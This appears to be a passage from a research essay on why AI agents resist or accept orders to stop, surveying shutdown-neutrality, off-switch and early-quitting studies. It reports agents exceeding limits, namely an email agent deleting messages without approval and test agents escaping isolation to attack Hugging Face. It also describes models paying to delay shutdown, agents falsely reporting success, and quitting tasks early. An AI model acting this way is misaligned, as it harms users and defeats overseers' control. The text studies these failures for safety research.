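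If the agents had obeyed mainly because they recognised a test, we would expect more resistance on SWE-chat than on the others. The rate of resistance on SWE-chat was between the rates on the others, and four of the seven models never resisted there. This is mildly reassuring, although the scores reflect the judges' opinions and don't measure what the agents recognised.

Every goal in these tests came from the prompt, so the results are weak evidence about goals that an agent might pick up in training. An agent that kept anyone from sending a request would also get a perfect score.

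Developers don't always leave the decision to the agent. In one of the sessions recorded for *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked for a change to a project's README file, the page that introduces the software. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. An interrupt like this stops the agent from outside, as long as the user can reach the controls.

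### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, could not reach them in February 2026. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through chat messages. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it began deleting messages anyway.

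Yue's screenshots show her asking at six in the evening what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told the agent not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, with a note in one of its commands to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue ran to the computer hosting it and killed the processes.

Fortune (2026) reports that a speaker at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona later told a more dramatic version, in which the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. But the screenshots show a plan to spare recent messages and a list of others to keep. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails, and attributes the account to her. PC Gamer (2026) raises the possibility that none of it happened, because it seems odd that Yue never tried the single word "stop".

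A bare "stop" would probably have worked, since another user told Yue that it makes OpenClaw abort whatever it is doing. In test version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that trigger an abort, and allowed for exclamation marks, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The software therefore probably didn't treat two of Yue's messages as stop commands. They may have waited in a queue while the agent kept working, in which case the model had no order to disobey. The screenshots don't show whether the model read them in time.

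Yue says the deletions themselves happened because the agent had lost her instruction. A model can take in only so much text at once. When a session approaches that limit, the harness has the model write a summary and continues from that, a process developers call compaction. Her method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says her instruction was lost in the process.

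Someone suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to take the initiative. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed something.

After Yue described what the agent had done, it seemed to confess. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes it as admitting that it had violated her instruction and telling her she was right to be upset. Models often agree when given an accusation and a description of what happened, so the apology is little evidence of what the agent had in its context when it started deleting.

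### Rules that vanish from a summary

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using a different inbox and the open model gpt-oss-120b. In each of 100 runs, they asked the model to suggest deletions but not to act until told, compacted the session once it passed 100,000 tokens, and then restarted the model with a short message such as "continue".

The agent deleted nothing in any session before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent broke the rule in 28 of those (37%), compared with 8% of the sessions where the summary had kept it. This strongly supports Yue's explanation, at least as something that can happen.

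When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction not to act in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In at least one of the original sessions, the compaction summary had changed the job from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. An agent that receives such a summary and a reminder not to act has conflicting instructions, and deleting now looks like the task.

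Summaries generally seem to preserve the task better than the constraints on it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild existing programs without copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the old program in a new one. On average, the first summary had lost about one of these three rules, and the tenth about two. In real sessions from SWE-chat, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

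After compaction, an agent can recover its progress from the files it has written, but it may lose a rule that the user mentioned only in conversation. In the inequality, compaction therefore leaves G, the agent's reason to carry on, in place but can erase O, the order to hold back. An agent that would have obeyed the order without hesitation may then keep working because it no longer has the order, just as an obedient corporal may keep fighting if he never hears of the armistice.

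A competing explanation is that long conversations weaken a rule because the model pays less attention to each part of them. *Governance Decay* (2026) attributes this view to other researchers, who found that prohibitions lose their effect as a conversation grows, but argues that compaction deletes the constraints. The case of Wang's inbox supports the deletion explanation, since the rule held in all 100 sessions until the summary replaced the conversation.

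A lost instruction and an unrecognised command are enough to explain why Yue's agent didn't stop, without any motive to resist. The agent wouldn't have deleted anything without a goal, and a wish to finish might also have kept it going. To detect that wish, someone would have to show that the model had read and understood her messages before it issued its next command.

### The attack on Hugging Face

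A much larger incident in July 2026 is sometimes cited as a case of agents that would not stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes how OpenAI's agents got round the controls isolating them from the internet during internal security tests and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards.

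The agents were persistent and treated a barrier as something to get past, but the article does not describe them refusing an order to stop. A soldier who cuts through barbed wire in an attack may still halt when his officer tells him to, so the incident does not show how these agents would have responded to a genuine order.

The article recommends testing beforehand whether agents will stop, using what it calls a stand-down drill. The organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they are doing nothing and can no longer use its systems. It should run the drill on agents working as a team, because tests of one agent at a time, like those in *ShutdownMod*, can miss what several can do together.

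## Agents that stop early or choose to leave

Some agents work at a blocked repair until the budget runs out, but others submit a job as finished when they have barely started it, or leave a conversation when given the option. If something like fatigue causes this, the running cost c is not always near zero for agents, and an order to stop might sometimes suit them as it suited the soldiers.

### Three ways to leave a conversation

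Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models three ways to leave a conversation and counted how often they left. The model could call a tool, write a code word, or say it wanted to leave when the researchers asked after each reply. The researchers removed this question and the model's answer before the conversation continued. They described leaving as switching to a new interaction with a cleared context, and told the model that its choice would not affect the current interaction.

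The conversations came from WildChat and ShareGPT, two collections of real exchanges between people and OpenAI's chatbots. Three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and GLM-4-32B) answered every user message, with the earlier part of the original conversation as context. They left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model, the method and the collection.

Ensign and colleagues think these rates are too high, partly because each model was continuing a conversation that a different model had begun. When asked whether they wanted to leave, other models left more often after a reply from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 than after one of their own. The researchers estimate that this could inflate the rates up to fourfold, and they can't fully explain it. GPT-4 often gave the same one-line refusal, and other models frequently left after it, but GPT-3.5's varied replies had a similar effect.

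The other correction is for misunderstandings. When asked directly, Qwen chose to leave in 8,319 WildChat cases, but in 1,852 of them (22%) it had misread the question. For example, it might treat the question as the next text to translate if the user had been asking for translations, or as the missing document if the user had forgotten to paste one in.

With both corrections, the researchers put the real rates at 0.06% to 7%. Dividing 32% by four and removing 22% of the result gives 6.2%, slightly below their upper figure. But fourfold is the largest inflation they found, and the 22% comes from one model and applies only to the direct question, so some of the true rates could be well above the corrected ones.

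### What models leave

The researchers used Qwen's exits to list the situations in which models leave. These include abuse and requests for harmful material. Qwen also left when users insisted that they, not Qwen, were the assistant, when the subject was disgusting (such as a six-month-old tuna sandwich), and when the conversation became emotional, even over writer's block.

Qwen sometimes ended a conversation after a user pointed out a real mistake and it accepted that it was wrong. In one case it explained that leaving "prevents the user from relying on potentially inaccurate information". Leaving does little to help a user who still wants an answer, even if the reason sounds considerate.

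Ensign and colleagues then wrote 1,630 short prompts covering these situations and tried them on many more models. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. Most of the prompts (1,460) were requests for something harmful, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. None of the situations is a routine bug fix, though one in which a user keeps correcting the agent comes close.

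### Leaving without refusing

A model can refuse a request without leaving the conversation. Leaving often accompanies refusal, but in up to 13% of the real conversations a model left without refusing. The difference was clearest with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Successful jailbreaks made two Qwen models refuse less but often made them leave more. With some jailbreaks, the estimated rate of leaving without refusing reached 34%, compared with 0–2% normally.

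When a user asked for help covering up a bomb he had planted in a crowded building, however, the model refused but stayed in the conversation. The researchers think it stayed because it might still talk him out of the bombing. Most of the French mutineers of 1917 similarly refused to attack but stayed at their posts.

Across many models, Ensign and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a model refused and how often it left, though the statistical tests were inconclusive. So a model's refusal rate is probably a poor predictor of whether it would stop if given the chance.

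### Claude's way of ending a chat

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a tool of this kind in a consumer product. Claude may end a conversation only if the user explicitly asks it to or, as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. It must not do so if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. According to Ensign and colleagues, the instructions for Opus 4 also require it to warn the user first.

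Once Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send another message in it, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic introduced the tool mainly because it is uncertain whether models have welfare that matters morally, and wanted a precaution with few drawbacks in case they do. In tests before release, Opus 4 had shown what Anthropic calls a consistent aversion to harm, and tended to end harmful conversations when it could.

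The announcement covers only those two models and calls the tool an ongoing experiment. It gives no usage figures but says the vast majority of users will never notice the tool. A reporter for The Decoder tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation, but Claude kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). Microsoft's Bing Chat had an earlier version of the tool, which drew complaints that it ended conversations too often. Ensign and colleagues think this was because Microsoft used it mainly to avoid controversial replies.

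A user who asks Claude to end the chat is ordering it to stop, and Claude can obey by using a tool that ends the conversation. Obeying is much easier here than it would be for a coding agent, because ending a chat rarely leaves a repair half-finished.

### Finishing long jobs too soon

Agents also quit long tasks without being told to. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models 1,050 jobs in simulated businesses, such as booking shipments, maintaining equipment and publishing linked documents. They measured the size of each job by how much text a successful run exchanged with the software, which ranged from 64,000 to a million tokens. They allowed each agent somewhat more tool calls than the successful run had needed.

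The table covers runs in which the agent submitted a final answer and failed. It gives the percentage of those runs in which the agent had met less than a quarter of its goals and still had more than half its allowance left.

| Size of job (tokens) | All five models | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 128,000 | 5.2 | 15.9 | 1.6 |
| 256,000 | 15.3 | 36.6 | 3.0 |
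| 512,000 | 31.4 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| 1 million | 54.0 | 83.0 | 48.1 |

The 54.0% becomes 36.3% when measured as a share of all the largest jobs, including those that succeeded or ended in some other way. Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on short jobs, but when it gave a failing answer on the largest ones, it had typically met about 1% of its goals and used about 4% of its allowance.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had to publish 81 pages. It completed 11 and submitted a final answer after using 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls. After a neutral prompt to confirm, it submitted again without doing more work. Its context had not been compacted, so it had not lost the rest of the assignment to a bad summary.

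How often agents stop early depends a good deal on the test. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks with a limit of about 90 minutes. They attribute 79% of the unsuccessful runs to the agent running out of time and only 19% to the agent stopping by itself. They count 660 unsuccessful runs, but their other totals imply 732, which would reduce the 19% to 17%. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, 71% of the incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Almost all of those agents had taken some action before that.

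Models differ just as much. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked agents to build whole software projects and counted how often they declared the work done within 100 turns. Qwen3-Thinking did so in 49.0% of tasks, GPT-5 in 13.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. But GPT-5 never called the finishing tool in 84.5% of tasks, so a model that rarely stops too early may still be bad at stopping at the right time.

### Hurrying near a limit

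*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by the software company Cognition, describes another kind of early finish. In Cognition's coding agent, Devin, the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to treat its context window (the text it can take in at once) as nearly full, even with plenty of room left. It kept underestimating the remaining space, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

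Cognition had to put reminders at both the start and the end of the prompt to keep the agent from wrapping up early. It also turned on a context window of a million tokens but let the agent use only 200,000, after which the model behaved normally. This is one company's experience with its own product, and Cognition didn't report how often the problem occurred.

People call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name isn't evidence that the model feels anything. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues measured it in *Lost in Context* (2026) with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 4,095 for 12 disks. The researchers used other models to check each attempt for claims that the puzzle was too long to finish.

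Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up in this way in 73.4% of its failures and DeepSeek R1 in 66.3%. Sonnet 4.5, the model that Cognition had trouble with, did so in only 10.7%. In most of its failures, it attempted the puzzle and got it wrong.

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how much text a solution will take. After each answer, they asked the model how many tokens it thought it had needed. The estimates were about 24% too high when the answer had expressed worry about length, and 19% too low when it hadn't. But because the question came after the answer, a model that had just called the puzzle too long may have given a high estimate to match.

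The error also seems too small. At ten tokens a move, the longest solution would take about 41,000 tokens, or 51,000 with the extra 24%. That would still fit within 60,000, the low end of the limits the researchers cite, though any reasoning beforehand would use some of the space.

The researchers did further training using only examples of solving the puzzle without expressing the worry. This reduced the problem by more than half, which suggests that much of the giving up was a habit and not a lack of ability.

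### Four possible explanations

Models may stop early or leave because they imitate people. Characters in human writing often walk away from insults or withdraw after an embarrassing mistake, and Qwen's exits often resemble theirs. People also hand work over in stages and wait for a reply. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes qwen3.7-max ending a research project after about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but run no experiments, and it ended with "Ready for your next instruction", which would have been appropriate in a chat.

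Training may also have rewarded models for being brief. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) reports that many models are trained to keep their context short, and that some compact it long before they need to. When told to consider compacting only at 85% of the budget, Kimi K3 typically waited until about 84%. Without that instruction, it first compacted at 29%, and one of Anthropic's Opus models did so at 16%. But an agent continues with its task after compaction, so this is only indirect evidence about agents that give up. To test the explanation properly, someone would have to train two copies of a model, reward only one for brevity, and compare how often they quit.

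Many agents probably stop because they can't tell that work remains. *BABA-Bench* concludes that agents mostly fail to finish because they don't find the route to a solution. Li and colleagues describe seven models stopping on the same legal task after earning 80–87% of the credit, with about 20 minutes left. The remaining faults were probably hard to see, since all seven models stopped at nearly the same place. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested agents that act in simulated environments, 65–88% of the false reports of success came before the agent had made any progress. Those agents were badly wrong about the state of their work, which is different from being tired of it.

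Lack of ability can't explain everything. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 finance jobs in two different harnesses. It completed 18% in the harness used for their main tests and 84% in OpenAI's Codex, and its failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. The cause is unclear because the change of harness also changed the tools and how the agent managed its context. But the model could evidently do most of the jobs, and if it had a fixed dislike of long work, a new harness probably wouldn't have removed it.

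That leaves something that works like a preference, whether or not the model feels anything. A preference should depend on what the conversation is about and stay the same however someone asks. Qwen and the other models only partly meet this standard. When Ensign and colleagues reworded their prompts, models left at different rates but mostly left the same kinds of conversation. When the researchers changed the method of leaving, however, models left different conversations.

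One small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, often chose to leave conversations, but its choice depended heavily on the order of the options. Given harmless prompts, it left 59% of the time when the question mentioned leaving first and 11% when it mentioned continuing first. It would be odd to call that a preference about the conversation. There is better evidence that Opus 4 prefers to avoid harmful requests, although that preference may come from training to refuse them.

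### Whether an agent would welcome the order

A tired soldier welcomes an order to stop because it spares him effort he would rather not make. Whether an agent that stops early is in a similar position depends on why it stops.

An agent that wrongly thinks it has finished sees nothing to lose by stopping, because it estimates pG as zero. It will probably obey an order to stop, but it was about to stop anyway. An agent that underestimates its chances is more like the French soldiers who no longer believed in their attacks, and a little deference should be enough to make it obey. But the agents whose repairs were deliberately blocked often kept going when success was impossible, so poor prospects don't reliably make an agent ready to stop.

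An agent that hurries near a limit may be harder to stop. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 applied fixes more decisively to finish its tasks, and Kimi K3 behaved similarly when a shutdown notice mentioned its budget. A shortage of tokens can make an agent try to finish its task sooner, whereas exhaustion makes a soldier want to abandon the attack.

Training for brevity would most resemble fatigue if it attached a small penalty to each further step. Suppose finishing a repair is worth 45, deferring to an order to stop is worth 40, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent with 60 steps left stops, because the penalty reduces the value of finishing to 39, but an agent with ten steps left carries on, because finishing is still worth 44. Like a soldier's fatigue, the penalty matters less when the end is close. Developers can also add such a penalty on purpose.

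A model that tends to leave abusive conversations would more readily obey an operator's order to end one, much as a soldier who is sick of fighting welcomes an order to stop. Nothing in the experiments suggests that it would obey as readily if the user were polite and needed help with a broken program.

Ensign, Igbinedion, Liu and their colleagues did not order any model to stop, so they did not test whether early stopping makes agents more obedient. Biyani and colleagues tested how two of the models in Liu's study respond to shutdown requests, which allows a rough comparison. Grok 4.6 persevered best in the simulated businesses, meeting 73.4% of its goals on the largest jobs, while GPT-5.6 Sol met 34.1% and often quit. Both obeyed almost every shutdown request they could check, and neither was consistently more obedient than the other when they could not check. Two models are far too few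 to settle the question, but Grok shows that an agent can persist with a long job and still stop when told.

A better test would give one model two kinds of task, one that it often leaves when it can and one that it almost never leaves. The experimenters would interrupt both with the same order to stop, when the agent had done the same share of the work and had the same chance of success. If the agent obeyed more readily in the task it tends to leave, something in that task would be making it more willing to stop, as fatigue does for soldiers.

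## Ways to give an agent a reason to accept a stop

Developers who want an agent to stop when told can try to give it the motives it lacks. Researchers have proposed stand-ins for fatigue, the wish to go home, trust in the people giving the orders, and a soldier's fatalism about when he will die. AI companies already train their models to have something like a sense of duty.

### A cost for every step

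The simplest substitute for fatigue is a small penalty for each further step. Suppose a coding agent has a 90% chance of finishing a repair worth 1, and each step carries a penalty of 0.02. The expected reward is 0.9, which equals the penalty for 45 steps. With 60 steps left, the penalties total 1.2, so the agent gains by stopping. With ten steps left, they total 0.2, so the agent carries on.

But this agent would abandon any job with more than 45 steps to go, whether or not anyone had told it to stop. It needs a smaller penalty for each step to be useful on long jobs, and some deference as well to obey orders. Even then, as in the earlier example of a step penalty, it may ignore an order that comes when the repair is almost finished.

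Developers already train models with penalties of this kind, mainly to save computing. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes several. One method gives no reward for any response over a fixed length, and lowers that limit as training goes on. Another puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. A third deducts nothing up to a threshold length, then deducts more the further the response exceeds it.

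Discounting is gentler because it only shrinks the reward, multiplying its value by a number slightly below 1 for each step the agent still has to take. If that number is 0.95, the same repair is worth about 0.04 from 60 steps away and 0.54 from ten. The value never falls below zero, so the agent has no reason to abandon a long job on its own. But a deference of only 0.1 is enough to make it accept a stop when 43 or more steps remain.

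*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared language models trained on maths problems with and without discounting. On average, the discounted models gave shorter answers and were just as accurate. The comparison is slightly biased towards discounting, because the researchers considered only settings that had matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, then picked the one with the shortest answers. *ProCredit* (2026) found that discounting also shortened the runs of agents that work over many turns, in all three difficulty groups.

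Neither experiment included an order to stop. An agent that has learned to finish a repair by the shortest route may be no more likely to leave it unfinished when told to stop.

### Rewards below zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied a more extreme case in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They worked with AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run, and with a variant that knows its environment from the start. In their model, an agent dies when it stops receiving observations and rewards, so death is worth exactly 0 to it, although nobody chose that value.

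They prove that the variant avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative. If it expects ten more steps with a reward of 0.3 each, living is worth 3 and dying is worth 0, so it chooses to live. If someone subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −7 and dying is still worth 0, so it chooses to die, even though the subtraction doesn't change which of two equally long lives it prefers.

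Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. Developers would not have to specify a forbidden act, which a clever agent might find a way around. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to end its run is a hard design problem. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that shuts itself down at the first opportunity does no useful work.

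Another of their results is that AIXI itself, which has to learn about its environment, becomes more confident that it is safe with each risky step it survives, because it never observes its own death. Its estimate of the risk on its present course shrinks towards zero, whatever the true risk. A soldier who reasoned like this would grow bolder with every attack he survived.

The effect of the sign doesn't carry over directly to coding agents. When training compares each attempt's score with the average, subtracting 1 from every score also lowers the average by 1, so the model learns the same thing. Subtracting something for every step does matter, because longer attempts lose more, but this is the running penalty already described.

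### An agent that wants to be shut down

Soldiers welcomed an armistice because it let them go home. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose a counterpart for AI, which is to make being shut down an agent's only final goal. They argue that developers could train this goal with reinforcement learning, and that it avoids some of the dangerous behaviour that other goals encourage. It would also work as a tripwire, since an agent that became able to escape its restrictions would use that ability to switch itself off.

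The operator has to keep the shutdown switch out of this agent's reach to get any work out of it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes two ways to then motivate it to work. The operator can give the agent a secondary task to do if it fails to get itself shut down, or promise to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job.

If an agent always puts shutdown ahead of its task, the task may get very little attention. The agent would spend another hour looking for the shutdown switch even if it thought the search had only a one-in-a-million chance of success.

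The promise gives the agent the same reason to work that many soldiers had to fight, because finishing the job is the way home. It also gives the agent a reason to look for a quicker way. Some soldiers in the First World War shot themselves in the hand or foot to escape the front, which armies treated as a crime. An agent could do something alarming so that its operator switches it off. If a repair takes 60 steps and deleting a customer's files takes two, deleting the files is the faster way to get switched off.

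Goldstein and Robinson reply that an agent able to press its own off-button would press it. This is convincing for very capable agents, which could do the most harm. It doesn't help with agents that can't reach the button, and only those agents do useful work. The operator could remove the temptation to misbehave in order to be shut down by refusing to shut down agents that misbehave, but those are the agents that most need shutting down.

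However, the agent's demand to be switched off is very easy to meet. An operator who takes its threats seriously can switch it off before it carries them out, and so is better placed than one facing an agent that demands money or more computers.

The training could also go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that has come to value the steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. If its goal is shutdown, it gets a little reward for each step towards it, and it might stay on indefinitely to keep getting that reward.

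Even if the design worked perfectly, it would help only with shutdowns. An operator who halts a task but leaves the agent running delays the shutdown that is the agent's only goal. If finishing the repair would have led to that shutdown, the agent has the same reason to oppose the halt as a homesick soldier ordered to break off a winning advance.

### Trusting the person at the switch

A soldier may stop because he assumes that whoever gave the order knows something he doesn't. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled this motive in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure whether its planned action would be good for her. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. She knows what the action is worth to her, and if she is rational,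 she allows it only when it does her no harm.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits, a perfect judge allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot expects to gain 4 by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

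The table shows what happens as the robot grows more confident, and what happens if the human chooses wrongly 5% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the robot's confidence is q, which is at least one half, and the human's error rate is e, waiting is worth 10(1 − q − e) more than acting. The robot leaves the switch alone as long as the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that is 99% confident bypasses the human if her error rate is above 1%.

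The same threshold applies after the human has told the robot to stop. If she errs 5% of the time, her order lowers the robot's confidence from 90% to 32%, and it prefers to stop. A robot that was 99% confident drops only to 84% and prefers to continue.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the main result for any beliefs. With a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. They also derive a formula for a human who makes mistakes, when the robot's belief about the action's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

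Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here Δ is the advantage of waiting, π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her choices closely follow the action's value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

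Their example of the second term outweighing the first is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task and the toddler does not know when to stop it, so nobody should give the toddler an off switch.

These sums change if the bad outcome is much worse, say −1,000 instead of −10. At 99% confidence, acting at once is now worth −0.1, while waiting for the judge who errs 5% of the time is worth about 8.9. Thorstad relies on this kind of effect when he argues that a request to stop should make an agent take rare catastrophes more seriously, particularly if the person asking can express how worried she is, and that many agents would then want to shut down. His argument is more persuasive for dangerous work than for a routine bug fix, where the worst outcome is minor and passing tests may have made the agent very confident.

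Developers can't solve this by making an agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her use of the switch. If it had other ways to find out, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A coding agent has other sources, such as the bug report and the tests, and could well consult those instead of the operator.

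### Not minding when the run ends

A fatalistic soldier believes that nothing he does will change when he dies, so he does his job without trying to live longer. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes an agent that treats shutdown in roughly this way. The design removes the agent's reason to resist a stop, though it doesn't give the agent a reason to stop.

POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything the agent does until its shutdown. If two trajectories last equally long, the agent prefers the one with the better repair. It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. In practice, it reliably picks the option it prefers and picks at random when it has no preference.

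This is a gap in the agent's preferences, not a tie. An extra pound of salary won't settle the choice for someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music. In the same way, a slightly better repair at the end of a longer run doesn't make the agent prefer to stay switched on.

He proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent neutral, meaning that it never accepts lower scores to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely. Suppose an agent will score 4 if it is shut down early and 10 if it is shut down late, and the two are equally likely if it leaves the off-button alone. Interfering with the button takes effort, which lowers the scores to 3 and 9, but it cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 10%. An agent that maximises its expected score interferes, because that gives 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4, while leaving the button alone gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5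 × 10 = 7. A neutral agent adds the two scores without weighting them by their probabilities. It leaves the button alone, because that gives 4 + 10 = 14, while interfering gives 3 + 9 = 12.

A neutral agent would also not give up anything to be shut down earlier. The agent that Soares and colleagues described needed its utility from shutdown to fall within a narrow range to avoid both kinds of manipulation, but a neutral agent needs no such adjustment.

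### Training an agent to choose at random

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train agents like this. Their simplest agents move around a small grid collecting coins. A run ends after a set number of moves, but the agent can delay the end by stepping on a button. It plays many rounds in grids that look identical, and in each round its reward for a coin is

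λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where

- i is the number of the round;
- a is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length;
- k is the number of lengths available;
- c is the value of the coin;
- m is the most that the agent could have collected in a run of that length;
- λ is a constant below 1, which the researchers set at 0.9 for the grids.

In the fifth round, with two lengths available, the exponent is a − 2. If the agent has chosen the long run in all four earlier rounds, choosing it again earns 81% of the normal reward, while a short run earns 123%. The agent can't remember the earlier rounds, so it can't alternate between the two lengths. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random each time and then collect as much as possible. Dividing by m also lets a coin worth 2 on a short run earn as much as one worth 4 on a long run.

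*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* had already reported that this works for very simple agents. Cullen and colleagues tested more advanced agents on grids the agents had not seen. The agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing evenly between two lengths. They also collected 11% more of the available coins than conventionally trained agents with one training algorithm, and 18% more with another. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that choosing at random stopped the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

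An updated write-up on the forum LessWrong, *Towards shutdownable agents*, covers two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run with 99.5% probability and Llama with 79%. After training, both probabilities were close to 50%, and both models almost always chose the better of two runs of the same length.

The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts of a different kind, in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for every length of run. A neutral agent should never delay shutdown in these cases. After training, Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30%, and Llama's from 42% to 23%. Delaying shutdown had been each model's most likely choice on more than half the prompts before training, but afterwards it was the most likely choice on 0.6% of them for Qwen and none for Llama.

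The second pair of figures is impressive, but agents often choose by sampling from their probabilities, and a Qwen agent that did so would still pay to delay its shutdown in almost a third of these cases. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so only from 91% to 47%.

Qwen otherwise behaved much as the theory predicts. It favoured delaying shutdown when delaying improved its score whatever the length of the run, and was nearly indifferent when delaying didn't affect its score. Llama seems to have learned something cruder, because it became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so improved its score.

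### What neutrality leaves out

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up value. In a grid where a short run can earn 2 coins and a long run 4, a conventional agent takes the long run and earns 4, while a neutral agent picks at random and averages 3. If the long run could earn 100, the neutral agent would average 51. Both agents score perfectly on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. They acknowledge that total coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but an agent that maximised the total would prefer longer runs, which is the preference they want to remove.

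Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful. The grids are unusual because the agent decides exactly how long its run will last. If every option leaves some chance of each length, a neutral agent picks the one with the best total across the lengths, as it did with the off-button, rather than choosing at random. A conventional agent would often pick the same option.

A more serious gap for coding agents is that neutrality concerns the end of the agent's operation, and halting a task doesn't end the run. If an agent is halted halfway through a repair, POST allows it to prefer a run in which the repair is finished to one of the same length in which it isn't.

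The design also suits shutdowns that somebody else carries out. If the operator relies on the agent to end its own run, the agent has to choose between a shorter run and a longer one, and with no preference between them it might do either. To obey, it would need some deference as well as neutrality.

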